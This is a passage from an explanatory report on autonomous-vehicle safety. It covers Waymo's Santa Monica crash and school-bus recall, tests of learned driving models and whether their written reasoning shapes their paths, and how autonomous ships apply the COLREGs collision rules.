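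The comparison also starts both drivers at 17 mph, so it leaves out whether a careful driver would have been going that fast. A slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. Braking slowed the car from 17 mph to 6 mph or less, which reduced the square of its speed from 289 to 36 or less, a drop of at least 253. At 15 mph the square of the speed is 225, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped the car before it reached her. This is a rough estimate, because the speeds are rounded and it assumes she would have come into view at the same distance. Even if the car had not stopped, a lower speed would have given her more time to get clear, and she had already crossed most of the car's width when it hit her.

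The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in about 1.6 seconds. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was therefore probably speeding moments earlier. It may have been, but it could also have left the 15 mph zone at the limit and gained 2 mph in about a second of ordinary acceleration. The car's speed record would show which happened, but NTSB has not published it.

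There were several reasons to slow down before the girl appeared. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles at the normal drop-off time. But the car was already travelling at 17 mph, 8 mph below the posted limit, and Graubohm and colleagues found that even prudent human drivers rarely slow enough to stop for anyone who might emerge from behind a parked vehicle. Police said the girl crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). None of this makes the car's speed clearly reckless, but a school at drop-off time is where a driver has most reason to expect a child to cross like this.

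The car did better than Cruise's after the impact. It stopped almost at once and stayed in its lane. A remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and only later directed the car to move to the kerb.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near the school and what it did after the impact. A news report on Waymo of 9 November 2026 mentions the evaluation but gives no outcome. The NTSB, the other federal agency investigating, released preliminary findings in March 2026. At that point it had not determined a probable cause and was still investigating every aspect of the crash. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* notes that this was the second contact between a Waymo car and a child in federal records.

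### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

During the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia. American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop arm at these stops, and Texas law requires other drivers to stop and remain stopped. The Waymo cars often slowed or stopped before driving past. None hit anyone, but Michigan Public (2025) reports that one passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

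The cause was a conflict between two reasonable instructions, to wait for stopped school buses and to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, this caused no trouble around stopped school buses until an August 2025 software release changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road.

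The system could recognise the bus, yield to it, and then drive off as a courtesy. A person would see at once that an extended stop arm means traffic must stay still. Waymo had plainly designed its cars to yield to school buses, which stop on American streets every weekday, so the situation was not unforeseen. The failure came from a change elsewhere in the software, which activated an old feature in the wrong situation.

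Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Because the whole fleet ran the same software, one release put the fault in thousands of cars, but the company could also update them all within two weeks.

Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the Austin school district had documented 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it about the updates. The district asked the company to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. This would have changed the operational design domain, and it would have worked whatever was wrong with the software. NHTSA asked in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), whether Waymo had done so or planned to.

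At 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, however, an empty Waymo car was on an Austin street where a school bus was picking up students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) sets out what happened:

1. The Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three cars with human drivers passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The ADS sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
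4. Another human driver went past.
5. An assistant in Michigan answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

The ADS acted correctly and then sent the right question to a human assistant, who answered it incorrectly. The NTSB's preliminary findings do not explain the mistake, so it is unclear whether the assistant had a poor view, misread the question or was careless.

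The design made this mistake more dangerous than necessary. An assistant who wrongly answers "yes" makes the car wait a little too long, but one who wrongly answers "no" may send it towards a child. Waymo could allow for this by keeping the car stopped while its cameras show a stop arm, or by asking a second person before the car passes anything that looks like a school bus. Remote assistance works as a safeguard only if the human answers the question more reliably than the software would. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how companies use remote assistants.

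Five human drivers passed the same bus as Waymo's car. Waymo's safety board considered how often humans commit this offence before it decided on the recall. That comparison helps in estimating how much danger the cars add. It is a weaker defence of the behaviour itself, since the law requires the cars to stop and Waymo expects them to.

Another violation followed in Austin on 25 March, and the NTSB added it to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

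In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). According to NHTSA's summary, most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said every car had the update.

This does not mean that the update failed. It addressed one cause, the mistaken assessment that the car was blocking the bus, and the January incident had a different one. If most of the later cases also involved remote assistants, the software fix may have worked as intended even though the cars kept passing buses and putting children at risk. NHTSA is therefore investigating the causes of the later incidents as well as the update.

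Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging, but Waymo is cited only when someone records the offence and issues a ticket, and the period includes the summer holidays. A count of how often its cars met a stopped school bus and how often they failed to wait would be much better evidence, and Waymo presumably has the data to produce one.

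### A power cut and a flood

Two other incidents would be useful tests of unforeseen situations, but the evidence for them is thinner. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a news aggregator's article, reports that a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left Waymo's taxis stalled at dead traffic lights. They blocked streets and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, and in at least 63 cases someone had to come and move them. The same article says that in April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, drove into a flooded stretch of road. Its system had detected that the water might be too deep, but the car only slowed down.

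The article wrongly reports that the remote assistant in the January school bus incident confirmed that no children were present, so its other details need checking against an investigator's report. If those details are right, the cars at the traffic lights stayed put when they should have cleared the way, while the car at the flood identified the danger and kept going.

The power cut would also be a different kind of problem from the others, because it affected many cars at once. Dozens of cars stuck at dead traffic lights across a city can block a fire engine, and if they all need human help at the same time, there may not be enough people to give it. A test of one car at one broken light would not reveal these problems.

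### Which abilities failed

Detection failures were rarely the main problem. Uber's sensors detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before impact, and Waymo's cars often slowed or stopped for the school buses before passing them. Cruise's case is the clearest failure of perception. Its system lost track of the woman and misclassified the impact, which triggered the wrong fallback manoeuvre and caused the car to drag her.

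In Tempe, the software did not consistently classify a person walking with a bicycle, and its predictions depended on that classification. The school bus recall concerned a failure to recognise when a rule did not apply, and the incident of 12 January was a failure of human advice. Santa Monica is harder to classify because Waymo's car seems to have reacted faster than a person would have. If there was a failure, it was in not anticipating a child whom the car could not yet see.

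In Tempe, San Francisco and Austin, features meant to avoid needless braking or obstruction made things worse. Uber's car delayed braking to prevent false alarms, Cruise's car pulled over to get out of traffic, and Waymo's cars moved on to avoid holding up a bus. These features make sense in ordinary driving, when unnecessary stops annoy people and sometimes cause crashes. But in these cases the software had misclassified the situation and could not reliably detect its error.

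If the cars had followed a rule of staying still when in doubt, the woman in San Francisco would not have been dragged, and the Waymo car would have stayed behind the bus's stop arm. The rule would not have helped the pedestrian in Tempe, because the car was already moving at 44 mph. If reports of the power cut in San Francisco are accurate, dozens of cars there followed something like that rule, and an emergency vehicle waited 40 minutes behind them.

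## Can learned driving models cope with situations outside any list?

There are too many possible situations for designers to replace one broad rule, such as staying still when in doubt, with a separate rule for each. Suppose they describe a scene by ten features, such as the weather, the road layout and what the nearest pedestrian is doing, and allow five values for each. That gives 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, combinations, and an eleventh feature would multiply the total by five. Most combinations need no rule of their own, since braking for a pedestrian is right in both rain and sunshine. But nobody knows in advance which ones are exceptions, and some situations involve features the designers never thought to include.

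### The long tail

The exceptions make up the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. In *WOD-E2E*, a dataset of rare situations from Waymo, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much driving falls into the long tail. They searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs using hand-written criteria and a language model that can interpret images. The search picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of those, or roughly one mile in every 3,000 searched. If the same share applied to Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles, its cars would have driven more than 80,000 such miles.

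Xu and colleagues sorted what they found into 11 categories, including construction, cyclists, and debris or animals on the road. Another category, called "Others", covers everything else.

A learned model can respond to situations that nobody has listed. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match those in a large set of examples. The network then tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. If the examples include cars steering around boxes, mattresses and ladders, the network will probably steer around a sofa too, even without a rule for sofas.

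A learned driving model produces an output for every input, even one unlike its training examples. If none of the examples contained a hole in the road, the model may output the path it would give for a patch of dark tarmac, and nothing in that path shows that the input was unfamiliar. Many models also output a probability, but this can be high when the answer is wrong, because training ties it to accuracy only in situations like the examples.

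More training data helps, but the gains can shrink as the dataset grows. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the chip company NVIDIA trained a small driving model on different amounts of video. Going from 100,000 clips to 500,000 cut the error in its predicted paths by 13 per cent, but going from 500,000 to two million cut it by less than 1 per cent. NVIDIA held the amount of training constant, so the extra clips might have helped more with longer training. The error is also an average over mostly ordinary driving, so it would hide a large improvement in handling something that happens once in 3,000 miles.

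### Three designs and a sofa

If a sofa slides off a trailer in front of a driverless car, what happens next depends on how engineers have divided up the work.

In a modular design, separate networks detect objects, track them and predict their movement, and a planner chooses a path. The detector has to report a sofa in the road in terms the next module accepts, perhaps as an unknown object with a position and size. Engineers can check each report, so if the car hits the sofa they can find out which module failed. But the later modules don't get any information a report leaves out, as happened in Tempe, where Uber's system lost the pedestrian's direction of travel.

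An end-to-end model uses one jointly trained network to turn sensor data into a path. Xu and colleagues built a simple one from Gemini, Google's language model. It takes a single picture combined from eight cameras, three seconds of the car's own motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight on, and outputs a path for the next five seconds. A sofa in the lane needs no label, because the network only has to learn to match pictures like that with paths that avoid the middle of the lane. However, if the car hits the sofa, there may be no intermediate output to show whether the network detected it. Some end-to-end models keep tracking and prediction as internal steps, which makes faults easier to trace.

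A vision-language-action model also generates a written account before it outputs a path. Alpamayo-R1 does this as follows:

1. It converts images from two front cameras, and a record of the car's recent motion, into the units that a language model processes.
2. The language model generates a short text that connects a cause to a decision, for example that the car should move left because a sofa is blocking the lane.
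3. Another network takes the language model's internal state, which reflects both the images and the text, and turns random noise into a path of 64 points covering about six seconds.

Developers hope the language model already has general knowledge about sofas and trailers from sources other than driving. When NVIDIA launched its Alpamayo models in January 2026, it said that rare cases require models that can reason about cause and effect, especially in situations outside their training, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo family of open AI models for autonomous vehicles*.

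### Recorded drives, simulators and roads

The easiest way to test such a model is on recorded drives. The model receives a few seconds of video and outputs a path, which testers compare with the path the human driver took. The model's choice doesn't affect the next video frame, so its mistakes never accumulate. In a closed-loop simulation, the model's output moves the simulated car, so if the car drifts towards the kerb, the model has to drive from there.

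NVIDIA used both methods to compare Alpamayo-R1 with a version that outputs only a path. The simulation had 75 difficult 20-second scenes.

| Test | Path only | With written account |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives: average distance from the human's path | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |
| Simulation: scenes in which the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Simulation: scenes with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
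| Simulation: kilometres between events, counting only close encounters that were the car's fault | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

The improvement in staying on the road looks real. The fall in close encounters, which NVIDIA describes as a 25 per cent reduction, amounts to about one scene in 75 and is well within the margin of error. The other road users in the simulation also repeated their recorded movements, so a pedestrian would not hurry or step back in response to the car.

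The result on recorded drives is also less impressive than it looks, because the model produced six paths for each scene and NVIDIA counted only the best, although a car can drive only one. When NVIDIA measured the most likely path, on a different set of scenes, the average error was about two metres.

Distance from the human's path is a poor measure of safety, since braking and steering around the sofa may both be fine. Xu and colleagues therefore asked trained raters to score three possible paths for each scene out of 10. A model gets a rated path's score if it stays close to that path, and never gets less than 4. The best entry they describe, Poutine, scored 7.99. It generates a written account, as does AutoVLA, which scored 7.56. A lightweight model with no language scored 7.54. Poutine's developers had trained it using the raters' score as its reward, which probably explains much of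 its lead. These scores are a poor guide to how often a car would crash, because raters were told to deduct two points for a safety violation, the same as for one needless brake and one hesitation combined.

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, a 2026 study, tested six published models on rare scenes without further training. It concludes that models with written reasoning generalise better. One such model, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, scored highest, at 4.69, against 3.52 for the best conventional end-to-end model. But another, AutoVLA, scored only 3.13, below two of the three models without written reasoning. Most averages were between 3 and 5, the range for ignoring the route instruction or driving at the wrong speed.

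Training on recorded drives can make a model worse at driving. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measured how often AutoVLA got safely past a point of conflict in simulation. AutoVLA succeeded in 59.5 per cent of cases before extra training on recorded driving and in 22.7 per cent afterwards. Two rounds of training on its own simulated driving then raised this to 78.5 per cent. A developer who looked only at results from recorded drives could have missed the drop.

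There is much less evidence from real roads. NVIDIA put Alpamayo-R1 in a test car and reports that it drove through complex city scenes without human intervention, but its paper gives no mileage. If a difficult situation comes up once in 3,000 miles, a short test drive will probably not include one.

These collections of rare cases are also lists. Fail2Drive, a simulator test described in *BLUE* (2026), has 100 rare routes, including animal crossings and fully blocked roads. *nuReasoning* (2026) has 20,000 clips that people confirmed as rare, but a large share show roadworks. On its scale, which runs up to 10, 81 per cent of the clips score 5 or 6, meaning the car has to slow down or give more room but no collision is imminent. Only 0.4 per cent, about 80 clips, score 9 or 10.

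Developers try to keep test material separate from training material. NVIDIA tests in regions it left out of training, and Waymo's test set includes cities that are not in its training set. But developers find the test scenes with the same kinds of search they use to find the training scenes. A good score therefore shows that a model can handle new examples of known kinds of situation, but it is weaker evidence that the model can handle kinds nobody has thought to search for.

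### Does the written account cause the action?

A network may choose a car's path from the images alone, even if the car outputs "slowing for the pedestrian" before it slows and so seems to have reasoned about danger.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this by changing the meaning of a model's written account, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". The model then produced a new path from the same images. Any change of wording can shift the path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the original meaning. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

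AutoVLA's path barely depended on the content of its text. When the researchers inserted a decision from an unrelated scene, the path moved by about one centimetre on average. Deleting the text moved it by 45 centimetres, so the presence of text mattered much more than its content. Yet in 187 of 202 scenes, the path matched the direction given in the text. The two most likely usually agree because both come from the same images.

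Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of its text. Editing the text to include a mistaken decision moved the end of its path by about 2.1 metres on average, compared with 9.3 metres when the cameras were blank. But its unedited text was a poor guide to its driving, which matched the stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. This measure is crude because it depends on which side the path ends, so a car that moves right to pass a truck on a left-hand bend still counts as going left. However, AutoVLA scored 89 per cent by the same measure on the same dataset, so the crudeness of the measure may not fully explain Alpamayo's low score.

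NVIDIA had anticipated the problem. In *Alpamayo-R1*, it rewarded a model during training when its path matched its stated decision, and the share of matches rose from 62 to 85 per cent. Rewarding only the quality of the explanations improved them but reduced matches to 53 per cent, which is a good reason not to judge such a model by how sensible its text sounds. Manalu and colleagues tested the version of Alpamayo-R1 that NVIDIA released, which had not had this kind of training, known as reinforcement learning. Alpamayo 1.5 had, and its path was more sensitive to the meaning of its text than the earlier model's in all three kinds of edit. However, the researchers could still infer almost nothing about where it went from whether its text said left or right.

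Developers can also argue that written reasoning is useful in training, even if it contributes little while the car is driving, because it teaches the network which parts of a scene matter. NVIDIA's comparison with the path-only model gives this some support. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2025) found the opposite in its own models. Removing the written reasoning changed their plans little, while removing information about the car's motion and route changed them a lot.

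Even when the text has little effect on the path, it might show what a model has learned about danger. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, asked 13 models about causes in real traffic scenes. Some questions concerned people and objects that were not yet affecting the car but could within half a second, such as a pedestrian standing by a crosswalk. The models answered 48.5 per cent of these correctly on average, when guessing would score about 46 per cent across the whole test. The best model overall, a general-purpose model not trained specifically to drive, reached 70.6 per cent. Chembu and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong, which may have lowered some scores. They also found almost no relation between how well a model answered and how accurately it predicted paths, so a car could drive past that pedestrian correctly in every recording without representing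 her as a possible danger.

Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to turn images into a path, just under the usual limit of 100. Generating the text takes 70 of those, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about a metre. That delay is acceptable, but it allows only about 40 words or word fragments, and NVIDIA measured these times on a powerful workstation processor. NVIDIA says its newer Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, compared with 10 billion in Alpamayo 1.5. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA unveils Alpamayo family to advance safe, reasoning-based autonomous driving* reports that the company intends these models mainly for training smaller ones that would run in cars. Those smaller models would need their own tests.

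The text can also be wrong. Before reinforcement learning, one version of Alpamayo-R1 overlooked the barriers at a construction site and described "a straightforward driving scenario". An error like this can steer the car into the barriers if the path depends strongly on the text. If the dependence is weak, the car may still drive correctly, but engineers can't rely on the text to explain a crash or warn of one.

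### Noticing the unfamiliar

A car could be much safer in strange situations if it could detect that they were strange. One method is to compare the network's internal response to a scene with its responses during training and raise an alarm when they differ too much. Another is to produce several answers and check whether they agree. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes how Alpamayo can already generate several written accounts and paths for the same scene. If half the paths go left around a sofa and half go straight through it, the car should slow down. This method fails when all the answers share the same mistake, which is likely if they come from one network. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking whether the written account matches the path while the car is driving. That could catch a contradiction, but not an account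 and a path that are both wrong in the same way.

The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose a detector flags every difficult mile but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary ones. In 10,000 miles there are about three difficult miles, so the car raises three correct alarms and 100 false ones. Cutting the error rate to 0.1 per cent still leaves ten false alarms for every three correct ones, and a stricter detector will probably miss some difficult miles.

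How much this matters depends on what the car does after an alarm. Slowing down briefly, as at the parked van, delays the car by only about two seconds, so it can do so often. Stopping to ask a remote assistant is much more disruptive. If one in 100 of Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides included a needless stop, its cars would make about 30 such stops an hour, some of them in a traffic lane. Asking for help is also too slow for a sudden emergency. If an assistant takes ten seconds to answer, a car going at 50 kilometres an hour will travel nearly 140 metres in that time, so it has to slow down or stop before the answer comes.

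Training a model to be more careful has a similar drawback. In matching scenes without the hazard, AutoVLA's progress score fell from 0.978 after training on recorded drives to 0.915 after simulator training.

Detecting that a situation is unfamiliar also doesn't show whether it is dangerous. A pedestrian in a dinosaur costume may set off the detector even though the car only needs to treat her like any other pedestrian. A stopped school bus is a familiar sight, so the detector would probably not have gone off when Waymo's cars drove past one.

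An alarm is useful only if the car can then do something safe. *Drive the Thoughts* collected 150 pairs of written accounts and paths from Alpamayo 1.5. None of the accounts called for pulling over or abandoning a manoeuvre, because the model rarely or never generated such text. A car using this model would probably need separate software to pull over.

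## How does an autonomous ship judge the risk of collision?

Ships avoid one another by following the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, known as the COLREGs, which apply to every vessel on the high seas. An autonomous ship that knows another ship's position, course and speed can calculate much of what these rules require, including how close the two will pass and which has to keep clear. It is much harder to detect when the other ship is failing to do its part, or when following the rules has become dangerous. The evidence comes mostly from simulations, a survey of ships' officers and a few trials, so it is much thinner than the evidence on cars.

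### The rules a machine has to apply

Irish Statute Book's *Merchant Shipping (Collision Regulations) (Ships and Water Craft on the Water) Order* (2012) reproduces the text of the COLREGs. These are the rules that matter most for avoiding a collision between two ships under engine power:

| Rule | Subject | What a ship must do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Lookout | Watch and listen at all times, and use every other suitable means to assess the situation |
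| 7 | Risk of collision | Use all available means to decide whether there is a risk, and assume there is one if in doubt |
| 8 | Avoiding action | Act in ample time, make changes large enough for the other ship to notice, and pass at a safe distance |
| 13 | Overtaking | Keep clear of the ship it is overtaking |
| 14 | Meeting head-on | Turn to starboard (right), as the other ship must too |
| 15 | Crossing | Keep clear if the other ship is on its starboard side, and avoid crossing ahead of it |
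| 16 | Giving way | Take early and substantial action |
| 17 | Standing on | Hold course and speed, but act if the other ship does not keep clear |
| 19 | Restricted visibility | Go at a safe speed, and take avoiding action whichever side the other ship is on |

The ship that has to keep clear is the give-way ship, and the other is the stand-on ship. The stand-on ship must hold its course and speed so that the give-way ship can predict where it will be.

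Some of the boundaries between these situations are exact, and others are loose. A ship is overtaking if it comes up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other ship's beam, the line pointing straight out from its side. But two ships are meeting head-on if their courses are opposite or "nearly" opposite, and the rule gives no figure for "nearly". A ship in doubt must assume that the meeting is head-on.

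The software also has to keep a record of how each encounter began. Under Rule 13, an overtaking ship has to keep clear until it is well past, even if its angle to the other ship changes. Software that classified the encounter afresh at every radar update could start to treat an overtaking ship as a crossing ship and wrongly assign the other ship the duty to give way. Uber's car lost track of the pedestrian in Tempe in a similar way.

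### The closest point of approach

The closest point of approach (CPA) is the point at which two ships will be nearest to each other if both hold their course and speed. Software describes it by the distance between the ships at that point and the time until they reach it.

Let **r** be the other ship's position relative to own ship (the ship doing the calculation), and **w** its velocity relative to own ship. Then:

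t = −(**r** · **w**) / |**w**|²

d = |**r** + **w**t|

Here t is the time to the CPA, and d is the distance between the ships at that point. If t is negative, the ships have already passed the CPA.

Suppose an autonomous ship is going north at 15 knots. Another ship is 4 nautical miles to the north-east, on a bearing of 045 degrees, and is going west at 15 knots.

1. The other ship is 2.83 miles east and 2.83 miles north of own ship.
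2. Relative to own ship, it is moving west at 15 knots and south at 15 knots, a combined speed of 21.2 knots.
3. **r** · **w** is 2.83 × (−15) + 2.83 × (−15) = −84.9, and |**w**|² is 15² + 15² = 450.
4. The time to the CPA is 84.9 / 450 = 0.189 hours, or about 11.3 minutes.
5. In that time, the other ship moves 2.83 miles west and 2.83 miles south relative to own ship, so the distance at the CPA is zero.

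The ships will collide unless one of them changes course or speed. An officer could tell this without arithmetic, because the other ship stays on a bearing of 045 degrees as it gets closer. Under Rule 7, an unchanging bearing is a sign of collision risk. The other ship is on own ship's starboard side, so own ship must give way.

Like time to collision, the calculation assumes that neither vehicle will change speed or course. This is often a better assumption at sea, where Rule 17 requires one of the ships to keep its course and speed.

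Small errors in measuring speed still matter. If the other ship is actually doing 14 knots, the distance at the CPA is 0.14 miles, or about 255 metres, which is less than the length of some ships. A system that measured the speed slightly wrong could report a narrow miss when the ships were going to collide. Rule 7 therefore warns against assumptions based on "scanty radar information".

The autonomous ship can keep clear by turning to starboard and passing behind the other ship. How much room this leaves depends on the size and timing of the turn.

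| Turn to starboard | Passing distance if own ship turns at 4 miles | Passing distance if own ship turns at 2 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.52 miles | 0.26 miles |
| 30° | 1.04 miles | 0.52 miles |
| 60° | 2.00 miles | 1.00 mile |

These figures assume that the ship changes course instantly and loses no speed. A real ship takes time to turn, so it would usually pass closer. Porathe's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS* (2019) quotes a guideline from the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, that ships should aim to pass 2 miles apart in the open sea and 1 mile apart in restricted waters. In this example, a ship that waits until the other is 2 miles away before turning can no longer pass at the open-sea distance with any ordinary turn.

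### Simulating the options

One main family of collision-avoidance algorithms uses model predictive control. Like a driverless car's planner, such a system compares candidate manoeuvres, starts the one with the best score and repeats the process with new measurements. At sea, it must also work out which rules apply between its own ship and each other ship. It simulates each manoeuvre several minutes ahead, allowing for how slowly the ship turns and loses speed. The score combines collision risk, compliance with the rules, and lost time or fuel.

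The choice depends heavily on the scoring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system adds 100 points for every mile by which the passing distance falls short of a safe distance, 50 points for breaking the crossing rule, and one point for each degree of turn. The lowest score wins. These are the scores for own ship in the example, again assuming instant turns:

| Manoeuvre at 4 miles | Passing distance | Score if 1 mile is safe | Score if 2 miles is safe |
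|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 0 miles | 150 | 250 |
| 15° to starboard | 0.52 miles | 63 | 163 |
| 30° to starboard | 1.04 miles | **30** | 126 |
| 60° to starboard | 2.00 miles | 60 | **60** |
| 30° to port (left) | 1.04 miles | 80 | 176 |

Turning 30 degrees to port gives the same passing distance as turning 30 degrees to starboard, but it takes the autonomous ship across the other ship's bow, which it should avoid under Rule 15. The starboard turn is better only because of the penalty for breaking this rule. The safe distance matters just as much, because doubling it changes the best turn from 30 degrees to 60.

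A planner that repeats the calculation may correct the ship's course slightly at every update. The path may be efficient, but Rule 8 discourages a succession of small alterations because the officer on the other ship may not notice them, a problem cars mostly don't have. The scoring therefore needs to favour one clear turn and penalise later changes to the plan.

*Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17* (Eriksen, Bitar and Breivik, 2019) describes a system with three layers. The top layer plans an energy-efficient route. The other two use predictive control: the middle layer adjusts the route to avoid moving vessels and follow the COLREGs, and the bottom layer plans only a short way ahead and handles emergencies. It is encouraging that the system avoided collision in all three simulated scenarios, which included several rules applying at once and vessels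 that ignored the rules, but three scenarios are very few.

*A COLREGs-Compliant Motion Planner for Autonomous Maneuvering of Marine Vessels* (Bergman, Ljungqvist and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner for large ships that records which COLREGs situation applies to each nearby vessel. The planner builds a rough path from a library of short manoeuvres that the ship can perform, then refines it. The record stays fixed during the refinement, so if the planner has misclassified an overtaking ship as a crossing one, refining the path will not correct the error.

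Several ships at once are harder to handle, because the rules for giving way cover two ships at a time. An autonomous ship may have to hold its course for a ship on its port side while turning for one on its starboard side. Porathe gives the example of the crowded waters off Skagen, at the northern tip of Denmark, where giving way to one ship can create a conflict with the next. Shallow water may also rule out the turn with the best score. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) addresses collision and grounding together.

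### When to stop following the rules

Rule 2 requires sailors to consider special circumstances that may make it necessary to depart from the other rules "to avoid immediate danger". It also holds a ship's owner, master and crew responsible if they neglect a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen", a phrase the COLREGs do not define. Porathe summarises this as a duty to always follow the rules and also to depart from them when necessary to avoid an accident. The rules do not specify a distance or time at which the second duty replaces the first.

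Rule 2 is hard to program because it allows an exception to the usual rule without stating the conditions, so the programmer has to find a way for the ship to recognise when the usual rule does not fit. Mobileye could write a general exception that lets a car cross a solid line into an empty lane because it could describe the conditions in advance.

Rule 17 requires a similar judgement in a much more common situation. Suppose the autonomous ship in the example is the one going west, so that it is the stand-on ship. Its duties change as the other ship approaches:

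- At first it must hold its course and speed.
- It may take action as soon as it becomes apparent that the other ship is not acting properly.
- It must take action once the other ship can no longer prevent a collision alone.

If the autonomous ship waits too long, it loses room to manoeuvre, but if it acts too soon, it may undo what the other ship is doing. For example, a give-way ship that turns 30 degrees to starboard at 4 miles would pass 1.04 miles clear. If the stand-on ship slows to 7.5 knots at the same moment, the passing distance falls to 0.29 miles, even though each change looks cautious by itself.

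To avoid this, the autonomous ship has to predict whether the other ship is about to turn. A late turn, a small turn and no turn can look the same on radar for several minutes. The developers of MAXCMAS, a project led by Rolls-Royce, claimed that their system was "indistinguishable from good seafarer behaviour" even when the give-way ship failed to act. This is the developers' own assessment, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *The collision regulations and autonomous shipping* reports it with some caution.

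Sometimes even which rule applies is in dispute. The container ship *Ever Smart* and the tanker *Alexandra 1* collided outside a port in 2015, and the English courts had to decide whether the crossing rules had applied while one ship was leaving the channel and the other was waiting to enter. The Court of Appeal held that they had not, but in 2021 the Supreme Court held that they had. Roche (2023), a shipping lawyer, concludes from the case that autonomous ships may struggle with questions of law and that no redrafting of the rules could remove all the uncertainty. But he also points out that infrared cameras might have detected the tanker much earlier than *Ever Smart*'s master did, and if two ships avoid each other early enough, they don't need to resolve which rule applies.

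Rules 13 to 17 apply only when one ship can be observed visually from the other. When ships in or near fog are not in sight of each other, Rule 19 applies instead. There is then no stand-on ship, and both have to take avoiding action. An autonomous ship therefore has to assess visibility before it can determine which rules apply.

Deciding whether Rule 19 applies is difficult because fog often lies in banks, and the autonomous ship may be in clear air while the other ship is hidden. Porathe suggests comparing radar with daylight cameras and applying Rule 19 when a ship appears on radar but not on camera. However, an infrared camera may detect a ship that no human on board could have seen, and it is unclear whether that counts as observing it visually. If the two ships apply different rules, one may hold its course under Rule 17 while the other expects it to turn.

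### Should the rules contain numbers?

Porathe argues against rewriting the COLREGs to define "early" as a number of minutes and "substantial" as a number of degrees, though a programmer would find such rules easier to apply. He says a numerical rulebook would be very long, still wouldn't cover every situation, and would go out of date as ships and training changed. He would rather keep the rules general and put the precision in the algorithms.

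He suggests that developers take their numbers from recordings of the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which ships use to broadcast their position, course and speed. The recordings would show how far away officers usually turn in a given area and how much room they leave.

Practice varies from place to place. An officer on a ferry that crossed between Sweden and Denmark at over 30 knots told Porathe that the ferry kept out of the way of everything because it was so fast and manoeuvrable. An algorithm trained on that ferry's voyages would learn to expect stand-on ships to give way, which could be reasonable on that route but dangerous elsewhere. AIS recordings also include cases where officers acted too late.

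Hannaford, Maes and Van Hassel (2022), in *Autonomous ships and the collision avoidance regulations*, asked 223 licensed deck officers to choose between the existing rules and versions adapted for ships with no crew on board. Large majorities preferred the existing wording to each of these numerical versions:

| Proposed number | Share preferring the existing rule |
|---|---|
| Depart from the rules at a CPA of 0.5 miles, six minutes away (Rule 2) | 79.8% |
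| Use the same figures to define risk of collision (Rule 7) | 90.6% |
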